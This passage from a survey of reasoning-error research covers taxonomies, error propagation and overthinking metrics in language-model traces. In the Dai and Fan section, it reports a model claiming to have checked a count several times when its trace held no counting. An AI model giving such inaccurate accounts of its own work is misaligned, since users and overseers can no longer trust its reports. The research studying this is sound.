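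Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, built a clinical list from OpenAI o1's mistakes on MedQA, a test of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The model got 63 wrong. Before classifying these errors, the researchers traced the questions to their original question banks. In 14 cases MedQA had dropped a figure needed for the answer, and in 12 the question was ambiguous and the source had since corrected it. Removing these 26 cases eliminated 41% of the apparent errors, which might otherwise have been listed as reasoning failures.

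Two of the researchers coded the other 37 errors in batches of five, revising their guidelines after each batch. They arrived at four categories:

- **Information synthesis (11 errors):** In a lung cancer case, o1 gave too much weight to asbestos exposure and too little to weight loss, anaemia and decades of heavy smoking.
- **Therapeutic decisions (11):** It chose griseofulvin for a fungal infection when guidelines recommend itraconazole first.
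- **Diagnostic reasoning (9):** After a transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain), it started heparin when the next step was a scan of the blood vessels.
- **Foundational principles (6):** It did not recognise that a *p*-value assumes the null hypothesis is true.

These categories mostly describe which part of a doctor's work went wrong. That could help a hospital decide where not to rely on a model, but it doesn't show what was wrong with the reasoning. The model might have chosen the wrong antifungal because it lacked a fact about the guideline, or because it knew the guideline and failed to apply it.

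The evidence behind the list is also limited. OpenAI withholds o1's raw trace, so the coders worked from reasoning that the model wrote out on request. Liu and colleagues then gave the same 37 questions to three other models and concluded that each had its own pattern of errors. Information synthesis accounted for 11 of o1's errors, 5 of GPT-4.5's, 4 of o3-mini's and 3 of DeepSeek-R1's. But the researchers had chosen the questions because o1 failed them, so o1 was bound to have the most errors. The differences in proportion are also based on only a few cases.

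### Building a list from theory or from traces

The code and medical lists were built bottom-up, meaning that the researchers read the failures first and named the groups afterwards. DeltaBench's types also came from its annotations. In *Reasoning Jury*, the panel of models describes each defect in free text, because a fixed list might limit which defects the models find. A bottom-up list fits its data well and can include faults that nobody would have predicted, such as building the right string and then copying it wrongly. But its categories depend on the sample. The code list has a category for built-in functions and the medical list has one for ethics, and neither is much use for the other task.

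A top-down list starts from existing categories, which researchers apply to traces. *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) borrows its five classes from research on students learning to program: careless slips, gaps in knowledge, misconceptions, choosing the wrong procedure, and failing to see how the parts of a problem interact. Such a list lets researchers compare models with students, or one task with another. It also carries over assumptions, such as that one can tell whether a wrong rule reflects a misconception or a gap in knowledge. A teacher can find out by questioning the student, but someone who has only the trace may be unable to tell.

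The omissions from a top-down list can also matter. The original scheme for students had seven classes, and the paper dropped two of them because they describe answers that are poor but essentially correct. That makes sense in a study of wrong answers, but it leaves the scheme with no class for a model that reaches 67 and then checks it ten times.

*REASONINGLENS* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that displays long traces and flags their faults, using five categories drawn from earlier research. The categories are overthinking, safety (harmful content or leaked private information), knowledge errors, logical errors and formal errors (bad arithmetic, faulty code and broken mathematical typesetting, among others). Arithmetic has its own class in DeltaBench and is by far the largest category in the code list, so counts of "formal errors" from different studies cannot be compared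 without checking the definitions.

### One label or several

Researchers also have to decide how many labels to give each failure. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) has a model judge choose one label for the most critical mistake behind each wrong answer. The medical study also counts one error per wrong answer. Single labels are easy to compare because their shares add up to 100%, but they don't show when errors occur together. *UniCode* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, describes "cascading failures", in which several kinds of error occur in the same piece of code. With one label, the result depends on which error the judge considers most critical. If a model picks an unsuitable algorithm and also makes an indexing mistake, two judges can agree on both faults and still report different types.

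Using multiple labels records both faults, but the totals then depend on how finely the annotator divides them. If a judge reports a miscount and the subtraction based on it as two calculation errors, the model appears to make twice as many such errors. A main label with optional secondary ones is a reasonable compromise, provided that the published counts include the secondary labels.

### Overthinking as a label among others

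The choice matters most for overthinking. That label depends on where a passage falls in relation to the answer, so the same passage can also contain an error in the reasoning itself, such as a calculation slip.

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), a study of models whose weights are stored at reduced precision, uses GPT-5 to assign a trace exactly one of four labels: overthinking, logical error, arithmetic error, or a remaining category for format faults, hallucinations and anything else. GPT-5 must choose overthinking if the model found the right answer at any point but did not commit to it. Otherwise, it considers the other three labels.

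In the second version of the counting example, where the model abandons 67 for 66, this rule labels the error as overthinking and does not record the misreading that changed the answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) first finds the last point at which the model would have answered correctly. A model judge then looks only at the reasoning after that point and labels the main failure as an error of perception (for questions with images), calculation or logic, with secondary labels if needed. In the counting example, this method would record both that the model abandoned a correct answer and what kind of mistake led to this.

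The exclusive label can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each give 100 wrong answers, 40 of them caused by arithmetic slips. The first model always slips before it has found the right answer, while the second makes half of its slips afterwards, during later checks. Under the exclusive rule, the first model has 40 arithmetic errors and the second only 20, although arithmetic slips caused the same number of wrong answers in both. A developer who relied on these counts might overlook the second model's arithmetic and train it to stop sooner instead.

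The overthinking category in *REASONINGLENS* covers redundant cycles, such as repeated verification, that take time without improving the result. This is closer to verbose overthinking than to the GPT-5 rule, which picks out only cases in which the model had a right answer and lost it. *REASONINGLENS* can mark several errors in one trace, such as an early miscount and a later redundant check. A single passage is harder to classify when it fits two categories, as when a needless check contains an arithmetic slip.

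The tool's test set avoids this difficulty. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 insert errors into clean traces, and reviewers kept an example only if each error fitted exactly one category. On the resulting 130 traces, the tool's F1 with its strongest model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was 98.5 for safety, 87.0 for overthinking, 86.0 for formal errors, 65.1 for knowledge errors and 60.3 for logical errors. The scores show that the tool can find clear cases of overthinking, but not how it would label the mixed cases that the reviewers discarded, which models may well produce often.

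DeltaBench, by He and colleagues, comes closer to treating unneeded reasoning separately from error. Every section is labelled for both usefulness and correctness, so a section can be wrong and unhelpful at once. But redundancy is also one of the 23 error types, so the same repetition can be recorded in two places.

### Testing a type with a remedy

Failures grouped under one error type may share a cause, or they may only look alike. One way to find out is to apply a remedy for the supposed cause. If models make computation errors because they calculate badly, a calculator should fix those errors. It should also do little for a model that has misread the question, since a remedy that helps with every error can't show that one type has its own cause.

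Abdollahi and colleagues tried this on 439 failures they had labelled as computation errors. For each one, they wrote and ran a short Python expression for the operation the model had got wrong. They then gave the model the verified result and the correct part of its reasoning, and asked it to update the reasoning and answer again. This corrected about 58% of the errors, leaving 181, and the rate was similar for all four models.

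Some of the remaining failures also had other causes, such as mishandled loops, that a correct number could not fix. In other cases, the model failed to use the supplied result in its reasoning or made a new mistake. The label "computation error" was therefore incomplete for at least some of these traces.

The 58% is hard to interpret because the researchers found the faulty operation themselves, so the model received a diagnosis along with the calculation. They also compared the outcome with the original failures rather than with a plain second attempt, which would probably have corrected some errors on its own. They tried the remedy only on computation errors, so it is unknown whether the same amount of help would have fixed as many failures of other kinds.

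An experiment in *Reasoning Jury* suggests that once a model is told which steps are faulty, describing the faults helps it only a little more. Nemotron-3-super retried 877 AIME traces in which the panel had found defects. When the panel told it only which steps were faulty, 71.2% of the new answers were right. When it also received a description of each fault and its severity, 76.2% were right. Some of the original answers were probably right already, so these percentages are not repair rates, but the difference of five percentage points is a fair measure of what the added information contributed.

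In the medical study, Liu and colleagues tried to correct errors by intervening inside the model. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features that each ideally stand for one concept. They applied it to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small thinking model, and looked for the features most active around words typical of reasoning. Then they strengthened these features while the model answered questions, a technique called activation steering.

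At the lower of two steering strengths, accuracy rose from 56.8% to 59.7% on MedQA and from 70.8% to 73.9% on PubMedQA, a test based on research abstracts. The gain on a third test, MedMCQA, was not statistically significant. Doubling the strength did not further improve accuracy on MedQA or PubMedQA, but it made the traces much longer. On PubMedQA, they grew from 670 tokens without steering to 2,187.

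The researchers examined 15 of the features and sorted them by apparent function. One group seemed to direct the model towards the most important clinical details, which matches the information synthesis errors in their list. Another seemed to favour established protocols, which matches some of the diagnostic errors. These matches are only suggestive, because the same two people coded the errors and then interpreted the features.

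The experiment could not test the types because Liu and colleagues did not count errors of each type before and after steering, so the extra right answers could have come from any category. They had also built the list from a different model, o1. They acknowledge that the results do not show that steering a group of features corrects the matching type of error, and that showing this would require a larger set of labelled errors from the model being steered.

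A better design would apply several remedies to several types of error and record which remedy fixes which type. The error types in *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) would suit such a test. Its questions show a molecule or reaction and an observed effect, and a model that reads images has to choose the visible feature that best explains the effect. The researchers read the traces of three models and sorted the errors into failures of perception (misreading the image), chemical knowledge, and attribution (blaming the wrong feature). Attribution failures made up 71.4% of the strongest model's errors.

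A written description of the structure should fix only errors of perception, and supplying the relevant chemistry should fix only gaps in knowledge. If tests confirmed this, it would be good evidence that the two labels correspond to different causes. Attribution errors, the largest category, would be the hardest to test because they have no equally obvious fix. They may have a single cause, or they may be unrelated failures that all end with the model attributing the result to the wrong feature.

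## How errors in the reasoning relate to the final answer

An error's type doesn't determine its effect on the final answer. The same miscount can make the answer wrong in one solution but not in another, depending on whether the model goes on to use it. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) already labelled each trace separately for whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning contained a logical mistake.

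### The four combinations

Two labels give four combinations, shown here with the counting problem.

| Reasoning | Answer | How it comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | The steps support the answer. | The model counts 50, 33 and 16, and answers 67. |
| Flawed | Right | The answer does not depend on the error, or a second error cancels it. | It counts 17 multiples of 6, corrects this to 16, and answers 67. |
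| Flawed | Wrong | The model builds its answer on the error. | It keeps the 17 and answers 66. |
| Sound | Wrong | The model gives a different answer from the one it derived, or none at all. | It works out 67 and answers 76. |

Flawed reasoning can still lead to a right answer if the model repairs the error or drops the line of reasoning that contained it. The question may also be too coarse for the error to matter, as when only one multiple-choice option is near the miscalculated value. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* reports 24 traces with flawed reasoning and a right answer, out of a total of 237.

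In the extreme case, the trace is unrelated to the problem. Puduppully and colleagues trained some of their small models on traces taken from other problems. These models never wrote a valid trace, yet they answered 82% of problems correctly at the difficulty they had trained on. They solved nearly every problem with up to four operations but only 20% of those with 15, where always answering zero would score about 15%. The models must have solved the short problems without using the content of the steps.

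An answer that follows from true steps is true, but sound reasoning can still end in a wrong answer if the model reports something other than what it derived, or runs out of tokens before it answers. In other cases, the reasoning only appears sound because the checker missed an error. Puduppully and colleagues' program checks that each step uses the right quantities and gets the arithmetic right, but not that it combines the quantities with the right operation. A model that adds where it should multiply can pass the check and still get the wrong answer.

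Some measures of reasoning quality often rate reasoning as good when the final answer is wrong, because they don't test for truth. *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) scores the form of the argument. A classifier tags each sentence with its role, such as claim, evidence or warrant (the link between the two), and the score rewards well-formed sentences and orderly transitions between them. An argument that starts from a false claim can therefore still score well. Across 39 benchmarks and seven models, the score had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy. But on two years of AIME problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 had almost identical scores, 0.582 and 0.581, while their accuracy was 32% and 92%.

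### Following an error to the answer

A researcher has to follow an error forward through the trace to find out whether it mattered. Lee and colleagues built ReasoningFlow, published in June 2026, to do this. It turns a trace into a graph whose nodes are sentences or parts of sentences. The model's own text is sorted into eight types of node: planning, fact, reasoning, restatement, assumption, example, reflection (an opinion on an earlier step) and conclusion (a final or provisional answer). The 14 types of edge run from earlier nodes to later ones.

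| What the edge records | Edge types |
|---|---|
| How the model derived a step | infer, execute, restate, elaborate-fact, exemplify |
| Why it made a plan | proceed, verify, decompose, backtrack |
| What it thought of an earlier step | positive, negative, uncertain |
| Whether two claims agree | support, attack |

In the counting example, an "infer" edge would run from the miscount in step 4 to the subtraction in step 5, and an "attack" edge would run from step 4 to its correction in step 6. Step 7, which reaches 67, would have "infer" edges from steps 3 and 6 but none from step 4.

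Lee and colleagues developed the scheme on 31 traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, which four members of the team labelled by hand. They then used Gemini models to label 1,260 traces, which contain about 248,000 nodes. These traces came from three thinking models (DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and gpt-oss-120B) and two others (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B). Each model worked on 30 AIME problems, 198 graduate-level science questions from the multiple-choice test GPQA-Diamond, and 24 debating motions.

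For the mathematics and science traces, Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each reasoning step was valid. It saw only the question and the earlier nodes within two edges of the step, because whole traces were too long. The graph then sorts the errors by where they lead:

- **Unused:** no path runs from the error to a conclusion. The miscount in step 4 is an example, provided that the 66 in step 5 does not count as a provisional answer.
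- **Neglected:** the error is among the premises of a correct answer, like the two miscounts that cancel.
- **Faithful:** the error leads to a wrong answer, as when the model excludes 100 and answers 66.

"Faithful" here describes what happens to an error, and has nothing to do with whether the trace reflects the model's computation.

| Model | Test | Erroneous steps | Unused | Neglected | Faithful |
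|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AIME | 123 | 79.7% | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME | 215 | 89.3% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | AIME | 61 | 63.9% | 3.3% | 32.8% |
| QwQ-32B | GPQA | 3,398 | 82.8% | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA | 2,928 | 86.4% | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | GPQA | 1,409 | 75.2% | 7.7% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (non-thinking) | AIME | 83 | 33.7% | 3.6% | 62.7% |
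| DeepSeek-V3 (non-thinking) | AIME | 200 | 90.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (non-thinking) | GPQA | 438 | 39.0% | 23.3% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (non-thinking) | GPQA | 405 | 28.9% | 11.6% | 59.5% |

Lee and colleagues report that 79.6% of the thinking models' errors were not used in the final answer, 6.0% were used in reaching a correct answer and 14.4% led to a wrong one. These figures give equal weight to the six combinations of model and test. Pooling all 8,134 errors gives 82.8%, 6.0% and 11.2%. The two sets of figures differ mainly because gpt-oss-120B made the fewest errors, but its errors were the most likely to be used in an answer.

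Errors by the non-thinking models usually carried through to an answer, except for DeepSeek-V3 on AIME. This is probably because these models seldom abandon a line of reasoning, so most of what they write ends up in the solution. Lee and colleagues think the multiple-choice format partly explains the neglected errors on GPQA, since a model can write down a molecule's structure incorrectly and still pick the right option. Qwen2.5-32B's share of neglected errors was higher on GPQA (23.3%) than on AIME (3.6%), which fits this explanation, but QwQ-32B's share was lower on GPQA.

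These percentages are approximate because both the judge and the labelling model make mistakes. Lee and colleagues examined 153 of the errors the judge reported. They agreed with 61%, partly agreed with another 19%, and found that the remaining 20% were not errors. They didn't measure how many real errors the judge missed. The labelling model can overlook an edge, which makes a used error look unused. This had happened in three of a sample of 30 errors labelled unused. Of the other 27, the reasoning model had switched to a different strategy in 12, corrected the step in ten, and rejected the assumption behind it in three. In the last two, the erroneous fact was irrelevant.

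Relabelling DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces with GPT-5.1 also left the unused share almost unchanged, at 89.7% compared with 89.3% before. But the neglected share rose from 3.7% to 9.2% and the faithful share fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The finding that most errors don't reach an answer is therefore much more reliable than the split between those that do.

### Corrections made along the way

Thinking models often check a step soon after writing it. Lee and colleagues call this local verification and counted 19.1 cases per trace, compared with 6.1 checks of a finished answer. When the model explicitly corrected an earlier step, the judge rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of the replacements valid. The replacements also contributed to a correct final answer more often, in 20% of cases compared with 5%.

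These corrections improve the reasoning on average and help explain why so many errors go unused. The 64% is surprising, though, because it means the judge rated most of the corrected steps as already valid. Either the models often replaced good steps, or they fixed faults that the judge missed.

The models' comments on their own steps roughly indicated whether those steps were valid. In the three thinking models, 78.1% of steps were valid when the model commented on them positively, 66.2% when it expressed uncertainty and 45.6% when it commented negatively. A remark such as "this seems wrong" is therefore a reason to check a step, though nearly half of the steps with negative comments were valid.

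These results all concern the written argument. Lee and colleagues also tested whether the links between its steps match the model's computation. They hid one step from the model and measured how much its predictions for later steps changed. In QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, this measure predicted the graph's edges no better than choosing the nearest earlier steps. An error with no path to the answer in the graph may still have affected the answer.

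### How many errors right and wrong answers have

*Reasoning Jury*, published in August 2026, compares the number of defects in traces with right and wrong answers, but doesn't follow individual errors through to the answer. A panel of four open-weight models read 1,920 traces by nemotron-3-super, 64 for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2026. The answer was correct in 80% of the traces. Traces with wrong answers had about five times as many defects on average as those with right answers (4.86 and 0.99), and nearly 14 times as many defects that the panel rated fatal (2.31 and 0.17).

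The panel's instructions reserve the rating "fatal" for reasoning that would teach a model a false general rule or fact, such as a wrong formula or invented evidence. A slip in one calculation counts as major, even if it makes the answer wrong. Steps that build on a fatal defect are also rated fatal. If the panel followed these instructions, the link between fatal defects and wrong answers is a real finding, not just a consequence of the definition. But the paper did not validate the severity ratings, and a model judge may rate a defect fatal because it led to a wrong answer.

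The panel also saw each final answer. It had no answer key, but a judge able to solve the problem would know when the answer was wrong and might search harder for the cause. This could widen the gap in errors found between traces with right answers and traces with wrong ones. Hiding the final answer from the panel would make the test fairer, although a judge could often still work it out from the trace.

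The averages don't show how unevenly the defects were distributed. Only 505 of the 1,536 traces with right answers (33%) had a defect that the panel rated worse than neutral, and these traces had about three each. Of the 384 traces with wrong answers, 372 (97%) had at least one. One of the most common defects was reasoning at length from a false premise without correcting it, which the panel nearly always rated fatal. ReasoningFlow similarly finds that an error does the most harm when the model keeps using it.

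### Right answers for wrong reasons in small models

A study from January 2026 had much worse results. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the right answers given by three small models. In one example, a model is asked for 15% of 80. It multiplies by 0.2 instead of 0.15, then miscalculates 80 × 0.2 as 12, which is the right answer to the original question.

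The models were Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, none of them thinking models. Advani prompted them to write numbered steps on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), school science (ARC) and questions that draw on several documents (HotpotQA). Three model judges scored each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if partly flawed and 0 if wrong. Advani counted a trace as flawed if its average score was below 0.8.

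| Flawed share of right answers | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 44.3% | 59.2% | 62.7% |
| School science (ARC) | 45.8% | 47.0% | 61.4% |
| Several documents (HotpotQA) | 60.5% | 59.4% | 83.8% |
| All three tasks | 50.2% | 55.2% | 69.3% |

The 0.8 threshold allows far more wrong steps in long traces than in short ones. A four-step solution fails if it has one wrong step or two partly flawed ones, since either brings the average down to 0.75. The nemotron-3-super traces averaged 154 steps, so a trace of average length could contain 30 entirely wrong steps and still pass. *Reasoning Jury* flags a trace for a single defect of any consequence. If it had used Advani's rule, it would have flagged far fewer than 33% of the right answers, and the gap between the two studies would be wider.

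Some of that gap is probably due to differences between the models, since small models without training in extended reasoning are less able to notice an error and recover. When Advani prompted his models to criticise or verify their own steps, the average quality of their reasoning fell in most conditions, whereas the thinking models in ReasoningFlow generally improved the steps they corrected. The tasks also matter, as HotpotQA, where the models had to supply facts about obscure people and places from memory, had the highest rate of right answers with flawed reasoning.

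The scoring must also explain a good deal of Advani's 44% to 63%, because human annotators found far lower rates of flawed reasoning on the same kind of mathematics (3.5% in ProcessBench and 11% to 20% in DeepMind's 2022 study). Advani's models may be weaker than some of those in ProcessBench, but that is unlikely to account for a more than tenfold difference. His judges could give half marks to a terse or poorly explained step, which the ProcessBench experts would have passed if the omission did no harm. His example of a plainly wrong solution may therefore not be typical of the traces he counted as flawed.

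Advani suggests that Qwen-2.5-7B had the highest rate because its solutions were longer and so had more opportunities for error. But the score is an average, so extra steps lower it only if they are worse than the others.

### Which figures can be compared

The percentages in these studies measure different things, even when they seem to answer the same question.

| Study | Figure | Share of what | What counts |
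|---|---|---|---|
| Advani | 50–69% | Right answers by small models | Average step score below 0.8 |
| *Reasoning Jury* | 33% | Right answers by nemotron-3-super | At least one defect above neutral |
| Puduppully and colleagues | 31.6% | Right answers by tiny models on their hardest problems | Any failure in a program's check |
| Lee and colleagues | 6.0% | Erroneous steps by thinking models | The error feeds a right answer |

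The first three figures are all shares of right answers, so they can be listed together if each is defined, but we can't use them to tell how much better one model reasons than another. The similarity between 33% and 31.6% is a coincidence, since one comes from model judges reading competition mathematics and the other from a program checking artificial problems.

The 6.0% is a share of errors, so it does not belong in the same comparison. It is also easily mistaken for the share of errors that occur in traces with right answers, which must be higher because those traces can also contain unused errors. The 0.99 defects per trace from *Reasoning Jury* cannot be compared with any of these percentages either.

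Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons across studies because the judge and the rules stay the same. Examples are the comparisons between right and wrong answers in *Reasoning Jury*, among the three tasks in Advani's study, and between thinking and non-thinking models in ReasoningFlow.

### Wrong answers that the trace does not explain

A model can get a question wrong even if every step in its trace is correct. Developers and researchers cap the number of tokens that a model may write, and a model that reaches the cap while still reasoning gives no answer, which a benchmark marks as wrong. Following errors forward doesn't account for these cases, because it assumes that a wrong answer has a cause somewhere in the trace.

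In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items, such as a row of the letter "a" separated by commas, and made the row longer until the models failed. Half of the measured limits were about 50 items or fewer. Of 45,287 responses, 2,041 stopped at the cap of 8,192 tokens without a final answer.

A higher token cap solves only part of the problem. Dai and Fan retested 16 models whose reasoning had hit the cap, with four times as many tokens. Six now failed by giving wrong answers, but eight ran out again, often on rows of only 40 to 100 items, and their traces repeated the count over and over. Whether a cut-off response counts as a reasoning failure depends partly on what the model was doing when it stopped, and a study that reports only "wrong" leaves this out.

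With help from a language model, Dai and Fan also read 697 reasoning traces that ended in failure and sorted them by what had gone wrong.

| What happened | Traces |
|---|---|
| The model named an answer before counting, or described a method without carrying it out | 104 |
| It wrote out its own version of the row, or a numbered list, and counted that instead | 247 |
| It made a genuine count with a slip in it | 151 |
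| It kept rechecking until it reached the token limit | 140 |
| It reached a number that never appeared in its answer | 55 |

For each trace, they also asked whether a reader could derive the final answer from the visible reasoning. In 434 of the 697 traces (62%), a reader could not. One model, given 37 items to count, answered 36. It wrote that it had checked the count several times, but its trace contained no counting. Such a trace is hard to classify by error type because it contains no false step that leads to 36. An annotator forced to choose a label might pick "failed self-check", although the model may never have performed a check.

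Correct answers could be just as disconnected from the reasoning. Of 80 correct answers on rows longer than the model could usually count, 30 were given without an actual count. One model stopped counting at 93 and wrote that it would "settle on 198", which was the correct answer.

The 62% probably overstates how often this happens in ordinary tasks. Identical items are unusually hard to reason about in writing, because a note such as "50 so far" can't be tied to a particular place in the row. Three of the models could follow chains of instructions or keep a running total over much longer inputs in which each item had its own wording. Some providers also returned a summary of the reasoning instead of the raw trace, so the missing count may have been in text that Dai and Fan never saw.

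### Failures in question answering with search

A model that looks up documents as it reasons can also fail by drawing sound conclusions from the wrong material. He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan (2025), in *From Sufficiency to Reflection*, studied a 3-billion-parameter model that they had trained to search while reasoning. They tested it on 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require several facts. A model judge that knew the correct answer decided whether the documents and reasoning together contained enough to derive it.

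When the model answered wrongly, it had enough information to answer correctly in 48% of cases on 2WikiMultihopQA and 31% on MuSiQue. In the rest, it had stopped too early. It also gave 16 right answers out of 261 on 2WikiMultihopQA without enough information, perhaps by guessing or recalling a fact from training.

The researchers then read a sample of wrong answers and grouped the failures into three kinds:

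- **Retrieval failure (52.3%):** The model lacked information it needed. Asked where the founder of Leister Technologies was born, it found the founder of a different company, Esselte Leitz, and gave his birthplace. This group also includes cases in which the model found part of the information and stopped searching.
- **Reasoning failure (42.0%):** The model had enough information but contradicted it or drew the wrong conclusion. It found that one film director was born in 1936 and another in 1923, and concluded that the first was born earlier.
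- **Answer failure (5.7%):** The reasoning was correct, but the model gave a different answer.

When retrieval fails, whether the reasoning counts as sound can depend on how "sound" is defined. The conclusion about the Leister founder follows from the document the model found, so a judge who checks each step only against its premises might pass it, while one who checks the facts against the question would reject it.

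The published example of an answer failure is doubtful. The model had to say which film's director died earlier, that of *Girls School Screamers* or that of *Lucky Numbers*. In its trace, it dated the first director's death to 2007 and the second's to 2012, then concluded that the second died earlier. Its final answer was *Girls School Screamers*, but the answer key has *Lucky Numbers*. The trace's conclusion matches the key, which is presumably why the researchers called the reasoning correct. But it contradicts the trace's own dates, which support the answer the researchers marked as inconsistent. Some of the 5.7% may therefore be reasoning failures, or retrieval failures if the model found the wrong date.

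### What a step error predicts

According to the counts in *Reasoning Jury*, the panel found no defect above neutral in 1,043 nemotron-3-super traces, and 1,031 of these (99%) ended in the right answer. It found such a defect in another 877, of which 505 (58%) ended in the right answer. Finding no defect was therefore strong evidence that the answer was right, but finding one did not settle whether it was wrong. The model was right 80% of the time, and finding no defect would be less reassuring on harder problems, where more answers are wrong.

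This matters when a developer generates several solutions and has to choose one. Some early methods discarded any solution with a detected error. On these traces, that rule would remove 372 wrong answers and 505 right ones. Lee and colleagues expect methods that rely only on the validity of steps to do poorly on thinking models, and they propose also considering whether the final answer depends on an error. Considering how severe an error is may help too, if judges can rate severity consistently.

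Finding an error doesn't guarantee that the model can fix the answer. In the retry experiment, nemotron-3-super corrected 49% of the 372 flagged wrong answers when it had a description of each defect, and 39% when it had only the step numbers. It also turned 18 of the 505 right answers into wrong ones with the full description, and 27 with only the step numbers. Some of these changes would probably have happened on a second attempt without feedback, which the paper did not include for comparison.

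An error that doesn't change the answer to one problem may still lead to a wrong answer on the next. A model that multiplies by 0.2 to find 15% of 80 can only reach the right answer, 12, by making a second mistake. If it used the same method to find 15% of 200 and did the arithmetic correctly, it would get 40 instead of 30. By contrast, a model that makes a slip and then corrects it has shown that it can recover. To find out which flaws predict later wrong answers, researchers could change the numbers in problems the model got right and see whether it fails more often where its original reasoning was flawed than where it was sound.

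## Measuring reasoning that adds nothing to the answer

A trace can have no false steps and still be much longer than the question needed. Step 9 of the counting example is true and supports the right answer, so a judge that looks only for false steps should not flag it. Its only fault is that it repeats the check in step 8. Unlike a miscount, which is false wherever it appears, a repeated step is redundant only because of what the model has already written.

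Researchers treat redundancy as a failure mainly because it wastes time and money. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* that thinking models took five to twenty times as long as non-thinking ones on simple questions, usually with little or no gain in accuracy. Long traces also use up a limited token budget. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Know When to Stop* two competition problems on which a small thinking model found the right answer, kept verifying it until it ran out of tokens, and never gave a final answer.

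Repetition also makes a trace harder to follow and check. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 rated full traces and traces stopped early on a scale from 10 to 100. The shortened traces scored higher for coherence (57.5 versus 41.5) and were only slightly less complete (64.8 versus 67.6).

### Solution rounds and two kinds of efficiency

"Overthinking" became a common term for thinking models after Chen and colleagues published their study of 2 + 3 and other mathematics problems in December 2024. They split each response into solutions, meaning parts that contain an explicit answer, and defined two scores.

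Outcome efficiency is the average share of tokens that a model writes up to its first correct answer:

outcome efficiency = (1/*N*) Σ *c*ᵢ*F*ᵢ/*T*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of questions. For question *i*, *T*ᵢ is the total number of tokens in the response and *F*ᵢ is the number up to the first correct answer. The factor *c*ᵢ is 1 if any solution in the response is correct and 0 otherwise.

Process efficiency is the average share of tokens in solutions that use a new method, whether or not they are correct:

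process efficiency = (1/*N*) Σ *D*ᵢ/*T*ᵢ

*D*ᵢ is the number of tokens in solutions whose method has not appeared earlier in the response. GPT-4o grouped the solutions by method.

The response to 2 + 3 has an outcome efficiency of 39/901, or 4.3%. Its 13 solutions used seven methods, including counting objects and converting the numbers to binary. The first solutions using each method total 323 tokens, so the process efficiency is 323/901, or 35.8%.

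To score the nine-step counting example, suppose that its trace has 200 tokens, divided as follows.

| Steps | Tokens | Answer | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 65 | 66 | Add the multiples and subtract the overlap |
| 6 and 7 | 35 | 67 | The same, with the overlap corrected |
| 8 | 60 | 67 | Count the numbers divisible by neither |
| 9 | 40 | 67 | The same as step 8 |

The model first reaches 67 after 100 tokens, so its outcome efficiency is 50%. Steps 1 to 5 and step 8 introduce new methods, so its process efficiency is 125/200, or 62.5%. Process efficiency counts the repair in steps 6 and 7 as waste because the model fixed its mistake without changing its method. If the splitter had kept steps 1 to 7 together as one solution, process efficiency would be 80%.

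Outcome efficiency does not measure how a trace ends. In the version where step 9 excludes 100 and the model answers 66, the score is still 50% if step 9 has the same length, because step 7 contains a correct answer.

Chen and colleagues' results describe two early thinking models, with a non-thinking model for comparison.

| Model | Test | Accuracy | Solutions | Tokens | Outcome efficiency | Process efficiency |
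|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Elementary word problems (ASDIV) | 96.9% | 3.5 | 742 | 41.9% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Elementary word problems (ASDIV) | 97.1% | 4.5 | 845 | 45.9% | 64.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Competition problems (MATH500) | 93.0% | 3.2 | 2,408 | 52.3% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Competition problems (MATH500) | 96.4% | 4.3 | 2,704 | 51.0% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (non-thinking) | Competition problems (MATH500) | 75.4% | 1.0 | 553 | 75.4% | 100% |

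Llama-3.3-70B has the highest outcome efficiency on MATH500 even though it gets the most problems wrong. It writes one solution per problem, so its outcome efficiency equals its accuracy. The score is therefore a poor way to compare thinking models with non-thinking ones.

In more than 92% of the thinking models' responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct. The second solution often repeated the first one's method, and the third was more likely to try a new one. Both models wrote more solutions for easier problems. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.6 solutions on the two easiest levels of MATH500 and 3.9 on the two hardest, although its responses to the hard problems were longer.

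### Tokens after the answer has settled

In May 2026, Min and colleagues published a measure of redundant reasoning that does not need an answer key. They cut a trace at successive points and made the model answer from what it had written so far, a method called prefix probing. The "golden step" is their name for the earliest step at which this trial answer matches the model's final answer, and they count every later token as redundant. Step-wise Truncation Probing uses similar cuts to find correct answers that a model later loses.

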